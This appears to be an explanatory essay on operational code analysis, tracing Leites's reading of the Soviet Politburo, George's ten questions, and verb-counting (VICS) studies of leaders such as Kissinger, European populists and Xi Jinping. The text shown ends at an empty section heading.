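# Operational code analysis and the strategic beliefs of governments and AI companies

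## How Leites read the Soviet leadership from its texts

Operational code analysis is a method for working out a political leader's beliefs about conflict, history and strategy from what the leader says and writes. The leader's operational code is the set of these general beliefs, such as whether politics is a fight or a negotiation, how far anyone can foresee or steer events, what opponents want, and which ways of acting tend to work. Nathan Leites devised the method at the RAND Corporation around 1950 to study the rulers of the Soviet Union. Political scientists have since applied it to many presidents and prime ministers. It could also be used to study the more recent question of what governments and the heads of AI companies assume about one another as they compete.

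Alexander George, a colleague of Leites's at RAND who later revived the approach, explained in *The "Operational Code"* (1967) that the beliefs in an operational code shape how a leader sizes up a situation and weighs the options, but that the leader still has to judge each case. He thought the name was a misnomer because it suggests a rulebook in which a leader looks up the next move.

### Why analysts worked from texts

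RAND started in 1946 as a research project for the US Army Air Forces and became an independent non-profit in 1948, with the Air Force as its main client. Much of its early work concerned the Soviet Union's economy, military doctrine and leadership. The Politburo, the political bureau of the Communist Party's Central Committee, was at the top of that leadership. Its roughly one dozen members set the country's policy under Joseph Stalin.

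Outsiders could see almost nothing of how the Politburo worked. According to the Hoover Institution, it decided in June 1923 to make transcripts of its main agenda items, produced thirty-one by 1938, and kept them in top secret files that scholars could not reach for almost seventy years. Western analysts could not interview the members either, so they read the Soviet press very closely. CIA analysts tracked the order in which it listed the Politburo's members, and noted that Georgy Malenkov had moved up to fourth place between August 1948 and October 1950. Nikolai Voznesensky, the head of state planning, disappeared from view in early 1949, and Stalin had him shot in 1950. The analysts found no reference to him from his disappearance until December 1952, when an article attacked the "Voznesensky deviation".

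Myron Rush, another RAND analyst, took this kind of reading further. The sociologist Daniel Bell recounted in *Ten Theories in Search of Reality* (1958) that Rush noticed *Pravda* of 25 May 1955 had capitalised both words of Nikita Khrushchev's title, First Secretary, which the Soviet press normally printed in lower case. From this and a few similar clues, Rush argued that Khrushchev was beginning a bid for power. Rush was right, but such clues were thin and improved little over time. Three decades later, Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Politburo* (1988) still held that nobody could be certain how power was arranged at the top of the party.

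Leites asked how any member of the Politburo would reason about when to attack, when to bargain and when to give way. Only four of the thirteen full and candidate members in August 1923 remained by the end of 1930. But the survivors and their replacements shared a schooling in the writings of Lenin and then of Stalin, which anyone with access to a library could read.

The Soviet Union's military strength and interests are not enough to predict what it will do, because its leaders' beliefs also affect their choices. Many students of international relations in the early 1950s doubted that close study of an elite's doctrine had any bearing on their analyses. But suppose the United States pulls troops back from a disputed area. A Soviet leader who believes that adversaries sometimes make concessions in good faith will see an opening for a deal, while one with the same army and territorial aims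 who believes that adversaries concede only out of weakness will press harder. George makes a similar case for studying beliefs, arguing that leaders act on incomplete information, cannot calculate the consequences of every option, and rely on general beliefs to fill the gaps. If that is right, beliefs should matter most where the evidence is thin, and least where circumstances leave only one tolerable course.

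### From grand theory to rules of conduct

Leites was born in Saint Petersburg in 1912 and made his career in the United States as a sociologist and political scientist. The Online Books Page lists among his works *Language of Politics*, a collection of studies that count words and themes in political texts, but he did no such counting in his reading of the Bolsheviks. Leites (1950) gave the first results in *The operational code of the Politburo*, a 72-page RAND memorandum subtitled "a progress report". A 100-page RAND report carried the same date, 1 August 1950. McGraw-Hill published the study as a book the next year, Leites's *The operational code of the Politburo* (1951), the first in RAND's commercial series.

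According to an abstract of the 1950 report, Leites aimed to set aside the major theories of Leninism-Stalinism and look for "the rules which Bolsheviks believe to be necessary for effective political conduct". Those theories, about subjects such as the laws of history and the stages of capitalism, are too general to be much help in deciding whether to sign a treaty. They also left gaps where rulers needed guidance. Commentary's *The Study of Man The Role of Brains in the Total State* observed that Marxism does not cover the role of elites in a Communist society, so the Soviet elite had no formal doctrine of its own position. Leites looked for the rules of conduct in passages where Lenin or Stalin explained why a campaign had failed, warned comrades against an error or defended a change of line. He collected these passages, stated in general terms the rule that each seemed to rest on, and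 printed quotations in support.

Stalin's March 1930 article "Dizzy with Success" shows how a rule of conduct can be inferred from a text. In it, Stalin rebuked local officials for getting carried away by early results and forcing peasants into collective farms too fast. His account of events was self-serving, since the officials had been doing what Moscow wanted. But the rebuke still rests on the rule that a good Bolshevik stops in time, because success tempts people to overreach.

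The 1950 report gave only the significant rules for which Leites had found evidence by then, with some illustrations. A reader therefore sees passages that support a rule but cannot tell how many contradict it. Someone else reading the same texts by Lenin might draw up a different list of rules, and Leites's method offers no way to decide which list is better.

The other difficulty is that Soviet authors often wrote things they did not believe. Bell passed on a story from Alexander Weissberg-Cybulski, who had edited a physics journal in the Soviet Union before his arrest in the purges of 1937–38. The journal's articles credited research advances to dialectical materialism, the official philosophy, because politics required it. When the German Academy of Science asked for the secret of the new method, the editors did not know what to reply. Lenin's writings on tactics are better evidence of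 what he believed. Much of what he wrote before 1917 was argument with other revolutionaries about what to do next, and a leader who wants followers to act on a rule has good reason to state the rule he means. Even so, Leites was inferring private beliefs from published texts, with almost no private sources to check them against.

### The maxims

George condensed Leites's many rules into a handful of maxims, and the account that follows keeps to that summary.

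The maxims rest on a picture of politics as a fight to the finish. The Bolshevik shorthand for it was *kto kogo*, "who-whom", with the verb left out. Lenin used the phrase in 1921, when the party had let private trade return and nobody knew whether the capitalists or the Communists would win. Leites found a harsher sense in the texts, in which the missing verb is "destroy". In this view, the two sides cannot coexist permanently, and any agreement between them is a pause that each will use. The opponent understands this too and is ready to go as far as it can.

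The rules for attack follow from that picture. The party should *push to the limit*, putting its full energy into the objective and keeping up the pressure even when the opponent shows no sign of giving way or at first resists harder. Nobody can know beforehand how much an opponent will yield, so a party that limits its aims to what looks likely gives up gains it might have made. Once the opponent starts to retreat or offer concessions, the party should *pursue*. It should treat a concession as evidence of weakness and owes nothing in return. Diplomats of another school might ease off at that moment to reward good behaviour, which in the Bolshevik view would waste the best chance of further gains. But the party must also *know when to stop*, because advancing beyond its strength endangers what it already holds. The Bolsheviks condemned staking everything on an uncertain prize as "adventure".

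In defence, the party should *resist from the start* any encroachment, however slight, because an enemy bent on destruction will follow a small success by trying for a larger one, and resistance is easiest early. If the enemy is plainly stronger, though, the party should *retreat before superior force*. Lenin did so in March 1918, when he made a reluctant party accept the German terms at Brest-Litovsk and give up Ukraine, Poland and the Baltic lands. On this view, the party can retreat without disgrace to save itself for a later fight, but it would be disgraceful to lose everything by fighting on for honour's sake.

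Some of these rules conflict with each other, such as pushing to the limit and knowing when to stop, or resisting every encroachment and retreating before superior force. For nearly any Soviet move, an observer can find one maxim that recommended it and another that warned against it. In June 1948 the Soviet Union cut the road, rail and canal routes to the western sectors of Berlin. It kept up the blockade for almost eleven months while Western aircraft supplied the city, and lifted it in May 1949. "Push to the limit" fits the beginning and "know when to stop" fits the end, but both would have fitted equally well if Stalin had given up after a month or held on for two years.

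A leader chooses between two opposed maxims by estimating the balance of forces, and the code doesn't include that estimate. To make a forecast, an analyst has to learn from other sources how strong the Soviet leaders think each side is on a given issue at that moment. The code alone supports narrower expectations about how those leaders will interpret what happens to them. They should read an unreciprocated concession as weakness, be able to drop a position abruptly without feeling humiliated, and not expect a bargain to make the other side less hostile. Evidence could contradict any of these expectations, but not a list of maxims that covers every outcome.

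### The psychoanalytic layer

Leites (1953) returned to the subject in the 639-page *A study of bolshevism* and added an account of where the beliefs came from. He now quoted Gogol and Chekhov as well as Lenin, Trotsky and Stalin, to contrast the Bolsheviks with the Russian intelligentsia of the nineteenth century, whom he saw as moody, talkative, and unable to carry anything through. In his account, the Bolshevik character reversed these traits and prized self-control, hardness and purposeful work.

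Leites then turned to unconscious motives. Psychoanalysts call it "reaction formation" when a person holds down an unacceptable impulse by behaving in the opposite way. Leites thought Bolshevik conduct was partly such a defence, against a preoccupation with death and against latent passive homosexual wishes. On this reading, the Bolsheviks' dread of being used or overpowered by an enemy guarded against a hidden wish to submit.

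Bell considered this layer central. He discussed *A Study of Bolshevism* alongside other theories that explained Soviet behaviour by character, and inferred that people who had left the party were free of the ideology but kept the rigid personality pattern, which might account for the intensity of their feelings about it. He was also wary of how easily theories of Russian character multiplied. He remarked that a dichotomy can be split again indefinitely, like an atom, and cited one writer's claim that Russians love mushrooms while Anglo-Saxons fear them.

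The evidence for the psychoanalytic claims is much weaker than the evidence for the maxims. Nobody could psychoanalyze a Politburo member, and Chekhov's characters are weak evidence about the unconscious of Stalin's deputies. George therefore separated the two kinds of claim. A researcher can establish from Lenin's writings that Lenin saw concessions as a sign of weakness, without knowing where in his childhood or culture that belief came from. This work requires no training in psychoanalysis, and a second reader can check it. Researchers can still study deeper motives after they have identified the beliefs.

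That separation seems right, but it removes an explanation of why Bolsheviks would hold their beliefs so stubbornly. In the psychoanalytic account, the beliefs protected them from something worse. Without that account, it is an open question whether an operational code stays fixed or changes with experience, and the Khrushchev years soon provided evidence on it.

### Praise, objections and few imitators

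Clyde Kluckhohn, an anthropologist who had directed Harvard's Russian Research Center, praised the 1953 book highly. The philosopher Sidney Hook went further and wrote that "our future partly depends" on how seriously Western statesmen took its conclusions. The American Trotskyist Albert Glotzer quoted Hook's line in a hostile review, *A Studied Failure* (1955). Glotzer argued that "nothing really certain can be learned from the book" because Leites had treated Lenin's movement and Stalin's as one. He thought matching quotations from the two proved as little as comparing the Republican Party of the 1950s with the party of Lincoln.

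Glotzer dismissed similarities of speech largely because of his own theory that Stalin's state was a new kind of class society, but his objection doesn't depend on that theory. Lenin led a faction of exiles in 1903, while Stalin in 1936 ran a state with an army and a secret police. Both could say "Resist from the start" and be recommending very different things. A defender of Leites can reply that Stalin had learned his politics from Lenin's texts and taught them to everyone under him. That makes continuity likely, but analysts still have to show it case by case.

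In a second exchange in the same review, Hook had argued that if the Soviet leaders gave up their dogma of an attack from the West, they would lose their chief justification for dictatorship at home. Glotzer replied that the regime had hardened just when foreign intervention was at its lowest, and that it really feared the workers and peasants it exploited. They disagreed about what drove the dictatorship, but on either account the leaders had a reason to voice fear of the West whether or not they felt it. An analyst who treats such statements as sincere beliefs will overrate how threatened the speaker feels.

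Historians later criticised the wider group of behavioural scientists whom the US government enlisted to study the enemy. Robin's *The making of the cold war enemy* describes how these scientists brought their own "American" assumptions to what became a project of demonising communist societies. Leites is most open to this criticism in his selection of passages, because an analyst who already expects an enemy bent on annihilation will easily find quotations from Lenin to support that view.

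Leites's work drew attention, but hardly anyone copied his method. Some fifteen years after he had done the work, George subtitled his 1967 memorandum "A Neglected Approach". He blamed the neglect partly on the 1953 book itself, which combined several studies so closely that readers could not easily see what procedure to imitate. John Weakland, an anthropologist, had complained that the individual themes were clear but that Leites did little to connect them. This is a serious gap when maxims conflict, because the connections would have to show which rule takes priority. The method was also out of fashion. For most of the second half of the century, the leading theories of international relations explained what states do by the system they belong to, and mainly foreign policy specialists studied individual leaders. Leites had also written about Bolsheviks in Bolshevik terms, so a researcher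 who wanted to compare Lenin with an American secretary of state had no common set of questions to ask about both.

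## George's ten questions about a leader's beliefs

Leites had written down what the Bolsheviks believed. George worked out which questions those beliefs answered, and worded them so that an analyst could ask them about any leader. He set out the questions in the 1967 memorandum and again in a 1969 article in *International Studies Quarterly*. Later researchers usually cite the article. An American secretary of state may have no view on when capitalism will collapse, but will have one on whether the country's aims are within reach. George argued that no political leader can avoid such issues. Anyone who makes foreign policy has to assume something about what opponents are like and how much risk is tolerable, even without putting it into words.

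George sorted the questions into two groups of five. The answers to the first group are a leader's philosophical beliefs, about what politics is like and how far anyone can foresee or steer it. In shortened form, with the Bolshevik answers that George drew from Leites, they are:

1. What is political life essentially like, and what are one's opponents like? Politics is a struggle that only one side can survive, and the capitalist enemy is hostile, shrewd and strong, however friendly it may seem.
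2. Can one expect to achieve one's basic aims? Communism will win in the end, but the party could still meet with catastrophe on the way.
3. Is the political future predictable? The general direction is, but the route and the timing are not.
4. How far can leaders shape history? The party can hasten events by seizing its opportunities, and can also waste them.
5. How much is chance? Very little, because Marxist analysis can explain every important event and a disciplined party does not trust to luck.

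The answers to the second group are instrumental beliefs, about how to act in a world like that:

1. How should one choose goals? Pursue several at once, graduated from modest to maximal.
2. How should one pursue them? Push to the limit, pursue an opponent who gives way, and know when to stop.
3. How should one handle risk? Limit the means rather than the ends, and accept a grave danger if it lies several controllable steps away.
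4. When should one act? Neither too early nor too late, since at any given moment an action is either required or forbidden.
5. Which means are useful? Among others, threats and rude language, because a strong opponent calculates coolly and will not go to war over an insult.

Some of the questions overlap. Ole Holsti, a political scientist who drew up guidelines for such studies in 1977, treated predictability and chance as one topic. He also broke most of the other questions into smaller ones, such as how an opponent is likely to respond to conciliation and how it is likely to respond to firmness.

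The questions also worked for people far removed from Bolshevism. McLellan (1971), in *The "Operational Code" Approach to the Study of Political Leaders*, applied them to Dean Acheson, the US secretary of state from 1949 to 1953. McLellan had Acheson's speeches, some private communications, scores of interviews with friends and colleagues, and six months in Acheson's law offices discussing his career with him, which was far more than Leites had on Stalin. Unlike the Bolsheviks, who were sure of final victory, Acheson was still warning Americans in the autumn of 1952 not to feel that destiny favoured them. He also thought the United States could help countries that were trying to help themselves but could not "direct or control" them. Like the Bolsheviks, he distrusted his opponent's offers, and he was determined to treat Moscow's proposals on Germany in November 1950 and March 1952 as delaying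 tactics. McLellan noted that nobody would know whether the offers were genuine until the Soviet and American archives opened.

### Large aims and limited means

George gave most attention to the Bolshevik answers on goals and risk, because he thought Western governments had misread both.

A Western official choosing a goal will usually estimate what is attainable and aim for that. The Bolsheviks distrusted such estimates and preferred operations with several possible payoffs, in which a modest payoff was likely and the maximal one unlikely. The party would find out along the way how far it could get. They called an operation an "adventure" if it could end only in full success or severe loss. Suppose one operation has a 10 per cent chance of the largest gain, a 60 per cent chance of a small one and a 30 per cent chance of ending where it began. Another has a 50 per cent chance of the largest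 gain and a 50 per cent chance of ruin. The Bolshevik rule favours the first, although the second is five times as likely to achieve the largest gain.

The Berlin blockade shows the difference this makes. In June 1948 the Western powers were introducing a new currency in their zones of Germany and preparing to set up a West German state. By cutting the routes to Berlin, Stalin could hope at least to bring them back to negotiations. He might also keep the new currency out of the city, delay the West German state or, at most, drive out the Western garrisons. Western observers tried to decide which was his real aim. If they settled on expulsion, they would dismiss any Soviet talk of currency as camouflage, but if they settled on currency, they would expect a concession on it to end the dispute. George argued that Stalin need not have chosen a single aim. On 2 August Stalin told the Western ambassadors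 that he would lift the restrictions if the Soviet zone's currency replaced the new one in Berlin, and he also pressed them to postpone the West German government. He got neither, and when he ended the blockade in May 1949, the Western powers gave him a meeting of foreign ministers on Germany, which was close to the smallest of the gains he might have hoped for.

A long enough list of objectives, like the list of maxims, will fit any outcome, but the belief does rule out some actions. A Soviet leader would be acting against it if they turned down a solid partial gain to hold out for everything, or started an operation with no line of retreat.

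The answer on risk explains how the Bolsheviks could pursue large aims and still think of themselves as cautious. They controlled risk mainly by restraining the means. In Berlin the largest aim was enormous, but the means were barriers and supposed technical faults on the railway, and the Soviet authorities could reopen the routes at any time. War was possible, but only if the West sent an armed convoy, Soviet troops stopped it by force, and one government or the other then widened the fighting. General Lucius Clay, the American military governor, proposed a convoy, but Washington refused. Moscow would have had the chance to back down at every step. Even a terrible danger seemed acceptable to the Bolsheviks if it could come only after several such steps, because they expected to be able to stop the sequence before it got that far.

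Many American strategists drew the opposite lesson from Korea: a war stays limited only if its objectives are limited too, however restrained the means. In October 1950 the American-led forces that had beaten back North Korea's invasion crossed the 38th parallel to unify the country. China entered the war, which went on until July 1953. Because the Americans and the Soviets held opposite beliefs about limiting objectives, each side could easily misjudge the other. An American who saw Moscow pursuing a very large aim would infer that it was ready to run very large risks, when it might be planning to withdraw at the first serious resistance. A Soviet leader could mistake a deliberately modest American aim for weakness.

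The Soviet approach depends on the leadership being able to control each step towards war. On 27 October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, Soviet officers in Cuba took one of those steps without authorisation from Moscow when they shot down an American U-2 reconnaissance aircraft.

### The image of the opponent

The ten answers depend on one another. George thought the image of the opponent was the most fundamental, and the Bolshevik case illustrates why. The Bolshevik maxims are advice for dealing with an enemy bent on destroying the party. Much of that advice would serve little purpose against an enemy who wanted a tolerable settlement.

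George and Holsti relied on cognitive consistency theory, which holds that people keep their beliefs consistent with one another and act in line with them. *Profiling the Operational Codes of Political Leaders* (Walker, Schafer and Young, 2003) describes how Holsti used the theory to build a typology, treating a leader's view of conflict as a "master belief" and inferring the other beliefs from it. Holsti expected leaders who think conflict is permanent to be pessimistic and to see the future as hard to predict or control. They would therefore prefer limited goals, flexible tactics and force only as a last resort. He expected leaders who think conflict is temporary to be optimistic, set grand goals, stick more rigidly to their tactics and accept low odds of success.

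The Bolsheviks fit this scheme only in part. They thought conflict would end when capitalism did, and they had the expected optimism and grand goals. But they were also willing to retreat abruptly, and they condemned long shots. Their image of the enemy explains this caution, because a party facing a strong opponent bent on destroying it cannot risk everything on a single action. Their belief that conflict was temporary does not explain it, so in this case George's cornerstone, the image of the opponent, works better than Holsti's master belief.

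A harder test is whether the other beliefs change when the image of the opponent changes. In February 1956 Khrushchev told the Twentieth Party Congress that war with the capitalist states was no longer fatally inevitable. In 1959 he declared the victory of socialism in the Soviet Union final, meaning that no outside power could now restore capitalism there. Leites returned to the Soviet leaders' statements in the early 1960s and concluded, cautiously, that their fear of annihilation had eased. George reasoned that if Leites was right, the leaders might be less alarmed by slight encroachments, feel less urgency about pressing every advantage, and see an agreement as worth having for its own sake.

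Khrushchev's actions only partly support this. He pulled Soviet troops out of Austria in 1955 and signed a partial ban on nuclear tests in 1963. In between, he gave the Western powers six months to agree to leave West Berlin, and he shipped nuclear missiles to Cuba. A leader who no longer fears annihilation might relax or might feel safe enough to take more risks, and George's scheme does not predict which. The evidence that Khrushchev's fear had eased is also uncertain, because he was exaggerating the size of his missile force in those years and had good reason to sound unafraid.

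Acheson's image of his opponent moved in the other direction. One of McLellan's students, Stephen Ropp, coded sixty-five of Acheson's references to Soviet motives and behaviour. Up to January 1947, words such as "delay", "block" and "obstruct" predominated. From 1949, words like "subvert", "exploit" and "destroy" were common, and their use peaked after the Korean War began. Acheson came to see the opponent as menacing, but he still believed that the two sides could coexist and avoid war.

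Later studies reached similar conclusions. Walker, Schafer and Young report that real leaders mix elements from several of Holsti's types, and that their beliefs vary over time and from one issue to another. Philosophical beliefs change more readily with events than instrumental beliefs do. This is evidence against a strict version of the cornerstone idea, because if a leader's view of the opponent can change while the rules of action stay the same, those rules must depend on something else as well. Walker and his co-authors suggest that they depend partly on motive, because a leader's needs for power, achievement or affiliation make some ways of acting feel right regardless of what the world is like. This explanation restores Leites's link between belief and character without his claims about the Bolshevik unconscious.

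### From beliefs to decisions

George thought a leader's beliefs influence decisions but do not determine them, a weaker claim than many of his readers assumed. In his view, beliefs affect which information leaders notice and how they diagnose a situation. They also limit the choices leaders consider, so that some options look natural and others hardly come up.

Leaders can act against their own beliefs, and someone who knew only Acheson's operational code would have predicted the wrong policy on Indochina. In May 1950 he agreed to give economic and military aid to the French side in its war against Ho Chi Minh's movement. By McLellan's account, this violated Acheson's own strategic reasoning, but he thought it was necessary to get French support for NATO.

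If beliefs only incline a leader one way or another, a single case cannot refute the theory or do much to confirm it. Walker (1977), in *The Interface Between Beliefs and Behavior*, sought a more informative case and chose Henry Kissinger. Kissinger had published at length on diplomacy and force as a Harvard professor before he became Richard Nixon's national security adviser in January 1969 and conducted the negotiations with North Vietnam. Walker drew Kissinger's operational code from the academic writings and compared it with his bargaining. A politician's wartime speeches are part of the war effort and may justify decisions already taken, but Kissinger had written most of these works years before he had any decisions about Vietnam to defend.

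Walker also argued that Kissinger's own beliefs could make a difference in this case. Kissinger was near the top of the foreign policy hierarchy, his duties were loosely defined, and others in Washington were recommending different policies. If every adviser had favoured the same policy, his beliefs would have explained very little.

Walker found that Kissinger's bargaining was consistent with his operational code, and that Kissinger's beliefs together came close to the picture of politics in the prisoner's dilemma. In that game, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. A player does best by defecting while the other cooperates (*T*), next best if both cooperate (*R*), worse if both defect (*P*), and worst by cooperating alone (*S*), so *T* > *R* > *P* > *S*. In a single round, each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, so two self-interested players end up with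 *P* although both would prefer *R*.

Walker used an extension of the game, the metagame, in which a player chooses a rule for responding to the other's move. With two moves, there are four such rules: always cooperate, always defect, match the other player, or do the opposite. Matching is attractive because it guards against *S* while keeping *R* possible. Walker concluded that Kissinger's beliefs prescribed a consistent and predictable set of responses of this general kind. Some events of 1972 can easily be read this way. North Vietnam launched a large offensive in March, and in May the United States mined its harbours and stepped up the bombing. In October North Vietnam dropped its demand that South Vietnam's president be removed first, and Kissinger agreed a draft settlement within days.

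The events of December 1972 are harder to interpret. The draft agreement had stalled largely because South Vietnam's government rejected it, and the United States then bombed Hanoi heavily before the parties signed in January 1973. Nixon ordered that bombing, and he had his own beliefs and reasons for wanting to show Saigon American resolve. Kissinger's code may well have suited the policy without producing it. Almost any administration that wanted to leave Vietnam without appearing beaten would have mixed force with offers.

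George (1979), in *The Causal Nexus between Cognitive Beliefs and Decision-Making Behaviour*, called the two effects of beliefs diagnostic propensities and choice propensities, and distinguished two ways of testing for them. In the congruence procedure, which Walker had used, the researcher establishes the beliefs, works out what decision they would lead one to expect, and compares that with the actual decision. A match is stronger evidence if it recurs over a series of decisions, and weaker if the same beliefs would have fitted other decisions just as well. In process-tracing, the researcher uses memoranda, minutes and interviews to check whether the beliefs were part of the reasoning. George and Bennett, in *How to Do Case Studies*, later listed the chapter among the sources of their own approach to comparing historical cases.

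The political scientist Yuen Foong Khong later combined the two procedures in *Analogies at War*, a study of the American decisions in 1965 to bomb North Vietnam and send ground troops. Officials had both the 1938 Munich agreement and the Korean War in mind, and both analogies favoured intervening, so congruence alone could not show which had mattered more. But only the Korean analogy implied that China might enter the war, and Khong found that fear throughout the records and in his interviews. It could explain why officials chose the milder options for using force. Khong could separate the influence of the two analogies only because he had evidence of the officials' private deliberations as well as their public statements.

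Walker had no such separation for Kissinger. Yee, who surveyed Canadian foreign service officers about their operational codes, also objected that George had never given rules for deciding what in a text counts as which answer to his ten questions. Two scholars could read the same speeches and disagree about how hostile a leader thought the world was. Most studies in the 1970s also covered a single leader, and scholars could not say how much one leader differed from another until researchers began to turn the answers into numbers.

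## Turning speeches into belief scores

In 1998 Stephen Walker, Mark Schafer and Michael Young published the Verbs in Context System (VICS), a way to answer George's ten questions by counting verbs, and applied it to Jimmy Carter. The premise is that leaders who think the world is hostile will mostly describe other actors as doing hostile things, and that leaders who favour cooperation will mostly describe their own side as cooperating. A VICS coder records who does what in every sentence about politics and infers the leader's beliefs from the totals, whereas Leites looked for passages where the leader stated a belief.

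### From verbs to scores

The coder starts with a verb and its subject. The statement is a self attribution if the subject is the speaker or the speaker's side, and an other attribution otherwise. The coder then decides whether the action is cooperative or conflictual and whether it is a deed or only words, and assigns it to one of six categories: punish (−3), threaten (−2), oppose (−1), support (+1), promise (+2) or reward (+3). "Punish" covers any hostile deed, and "reward" any friendly one.

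*The VICS Test*, a master's thesis (Luengas 2020), gives the example of "Iran is taking over Iraq", a line from Donald Trump's June 2015 speech announcing his candidacy. The subject is Iran and the verb describes a hostile deed, so the line is an "other" attribution worth −3. Verbs without political relevance get a zero and drop out of the calculation (Kesgin 2011, *Political Leadership and Foreign Policy in Post-Cold War Israel and Turkey*).

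Suppose a leader's speeches contain 60 usable verbs. Forty describe what others do: 4 punish, 4 threaten, 8 oppose, 16 support, 4 promise and 4 reward. The other 20 describe what the leader's own side does, and 15 of those are cooperative and 5 conflictual. These counts give the following scores for five of the ten beliefs. In each label, P stands for philosophical, I stands for instrumental, and the number is that of George's question.

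| Belief | Formula | Invented leader |
|---|---|---|
| P-1, nature of politics | cooperative share of other attributions minus conflictual share | 24/40 − 16/40 = 0.20 |
| P-3, predictability | 1 − 6/5 × (1 − sum of the squared shares of the six other categories) | 1 − 1.2 × (1 − 0.24) = 0.09 |
| P-4, control | self attributions divided by all attributions | 20/60 = 0.33 |
| P-5, chance | 1 − (P-3 × P-4) | 1 − (0.088 × 0.33) = 0.97 |
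| I-1, strategy | cooperative share of self attributions minus conflictual share | 15/20 − 5/20 = 0.50 |

Luengas gives formulas for all ten beliefs. Those for P-1, P-4 and I-1 match the table in Özdamar, Halistoprak and Young (2023), in *Do Campaign Speeches Predict Foreign Policy?*

P-1 and I-1 run from −1, all conflict, to +1, all cooperation. This leader describes others as cooperating somewhat more often than not, and their own side as cooperating much more often than not. The P-4 score means that a third of the actions in the speeches belong to the leader's side. In VICS, this counts as a belief that others mostly drive events. P-3 depends on how evenly others' actions are spread over the six categories. It is 1 if they all fall into one category and 0 if they are spread equally, because actors who do a bit of everything are assumed to be hard to predict.

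P-3 and P-5 measure something very different from what George asked about. A leader who explained in detail why an enemy alternates between threats and promises would get a low predictability score (P-3) for it. The chance score (P-5) barely varies. With P-3 at 0.09, P-5 could not fall below 0.91 even if the leader's own side performed every action in the speeches. A Bolshevik who wrote that chance explains very little, as the Bolsheviks believed, could still get a chance score above 0.9 if his verbs were as varied as this leader's.

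The scores for the ten beliefs are also not all independent. P-5 is calculated from P-3 and P-4. George's question on timing has two scores, and one of them, the leader's flexibility between cooperation and conflict, is 1 minus the absolute value of I-1. Most applications concentrate on P-1, P-4 and I-1, which are the easiest to defend.

### Comparison groups and leader types

Politicians mostly describe the world in polite terms, so a P-1 of 0.20, which looks mildly friendly, means little without other leaders' scores for comparison. *European populist radical right leaders' foreign policy beliefs* (Özdamar and Ceydilek, 2020) uses a comparison group of 164 speeches by world leaders, with averages of 0.301 for P-1, 0.224 for P-4 and 0.401 for I-1. Compared with that group, the invented leader sees the world as more hostile but is more cooperative and more confident of being in control.

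Özdamar, Halistoprak and Young give averages for American presidents of 0.39 for P-1, 0.14 for P-4 and 0.59 for I-1. By that standard, the same leader is less cooperative than average. The presidents' figures come from Psychological Characteristics of Leaders (PsyCL), a dataset that Schafer and Joshua Lambert published in 2022. PsyCL's *Leaders* page covers 130 leaders from 34 countries and gives separate averages for Britain, the United States and the whole sample, so researchers can now choose which average to compare a leader with.

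The choice matters because researchers use these averages to sort leaders into types. Walker revised Holsti's typology in 1983 and ranked each type's preferences among four outcomes of a conflict: settle it, dominate, submit, or stay in deadlock. A leader's I-1 and P-4 scores determine which of the four types the leader falls into.

| | P-4 below average | P-4 above average |
|---|---|---|
| **I-1 above average** | Type A: settle, deadlock, dominate, submit | Type C: settle, dominate, deadlock, submit |
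| **I-1 below average** | Type DEF: dominate, settle, deadlock, submit | Type B: dominate, deadlock, settle, submit |

Type DEF has the same preference order as the prisoner's dilemma, which Walker had found in Kissinger's writings. Researchers classify the leader's image of other actors the same way, using P-1 and the share of actions the leader attributes to others.

The same speeches make the invented leader a Type C, whose first choice is to settle, when compared with world leaders, and a Type B, whose first choice is to dominate, when compared with American presidents. The scheme also classifies leaders as Type C for having an above-average control score, even though Walker describes Type C leaders as believing they have little control over history as long as there is no authority above states.

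Özdamar and Ceydilek applied the scheme to seven leaders of Europe's populist radical right, using 95 speeches, interviews and articles from 2013 to 2017. Geert Wilders (P-1 of 0.063) and Marine Le Pen (0.068) saw a much more hostile world than the average leader, while Viktor Orbán (0.413) and Norbert Hofer (0.643) saw a friendlier one. The researchers concluded that the seven had no common outlook. That may be right, but Hofer's score rests on five texts with 168 verbs. The study also used only texts in English, most of them meant for foreigners, and Orbán had good reason to sound friendlier to foreign investors than to Hungarian voters.

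Özdamar and Ceydilek expected the seven populist leaders to have low control scores (P-4), since populists blame outsiders for so much. All seven scored above average, and the researchers then explained this as the leaders' confidence that they could overturn the status quo. Both readings are plausible, so it is hard to say what a high P-4 score is evidence of.

### Xi Jinping and the crises of 2014

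P-4 is also central to *Prospect Theory, Operational Code Analysis, and Risk-Taking Behaviour* (Feng and He, 2018), one of the more ambitious attempts to connect scores with conduct. Feng and He tried to explain why China backed down in two crises under Xi Jinping. In May 2014 a Chinese state company placed an oil rig near the Paracel Islands, which Vietnam also claims. Chinese and Vietnamese forces confronted each other around the rig, and rioters in Vietnam attacked Chinese-owned property. China withdrew the rig on 16 July, about a month early. The second crisis came on 19 August, when, according to the United States, a Chinese fighter passed within 50 to 100 feet of an American P-8 patrol aircraft. China protested against the American flights but later negotiated rules for such encounters.

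Feng and He argued that Xi gave way because he felt strong, whereas some observers thought he was weak at home. They relied on prospect theory, developed by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, which holds that people tend to avoid risks when they think they are gaining and to take risks when they think they are losing. They used Profiler Plus, a program that codes texts automatically, to score 73 of Xi's speeches on foreign affairs and find out which applied to him. A rise in P-4 would mean that he felt he was gaining.

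Xi's average P-4 was 0.115 higher in 2014 than in 2008–2012, before he took charge of the government, and the difference was statistically significant. Feng and He compared him with his predecessor, Hu Jintao, whose P-4 fell from 0.28 in 2011 to 0.14 in 2012, the year China took a hard line against the Philippines over Scarborough Shoal and against Japan over the Senkaku or Diaoyu islands. The pattern fits the theory in both cases.

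But the result depends heavily on the baseline. Feng and He compared Hu with himself a year earlier, but compared Xi with the years when he was mainly vice-president. A new head of state will say "we will" more often, whatever he believes about history. When Xi is also compared with himself a year earlier, his P-4 rises by only 0.048, which is not significant. Some of the 2014 speeches also came after the crises, whose good outcome may have made Xi more confident.

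Feng and He deliberately left aside why China started the crises. This is a serious gap, because sending the rig was a risk, and by their measure Xi took it while he felt he was gaining. Other researchers have read a strong sense of control the opposite way. Kesgin describes work in which Tony Blair's high score on a closely related measure, belief in the ability to control events, helped explain why he pressed ahead in Iraq. If confidence can explain both invading a country and withdrawing an oil rig, researchers need a theory that predicts which to expect. Feng and He do offer one such prediction, that Xi's P-4 should fall before he turns to riskier policies. They call their argument a "plausibility probe", which seems right for a study of four crises and two leaders.

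Kesgin ran a broader test, scoring all the prime ministers of Israel and Turkey from 1991 to 2009 and comparing the results with data on what their governments did. Kesgin singles out distrust of others as the predictor of conflict, but that measure comes from leadership trait analysis, a separate at-a-distance method, and not from the operational code.

### What public speech reveals

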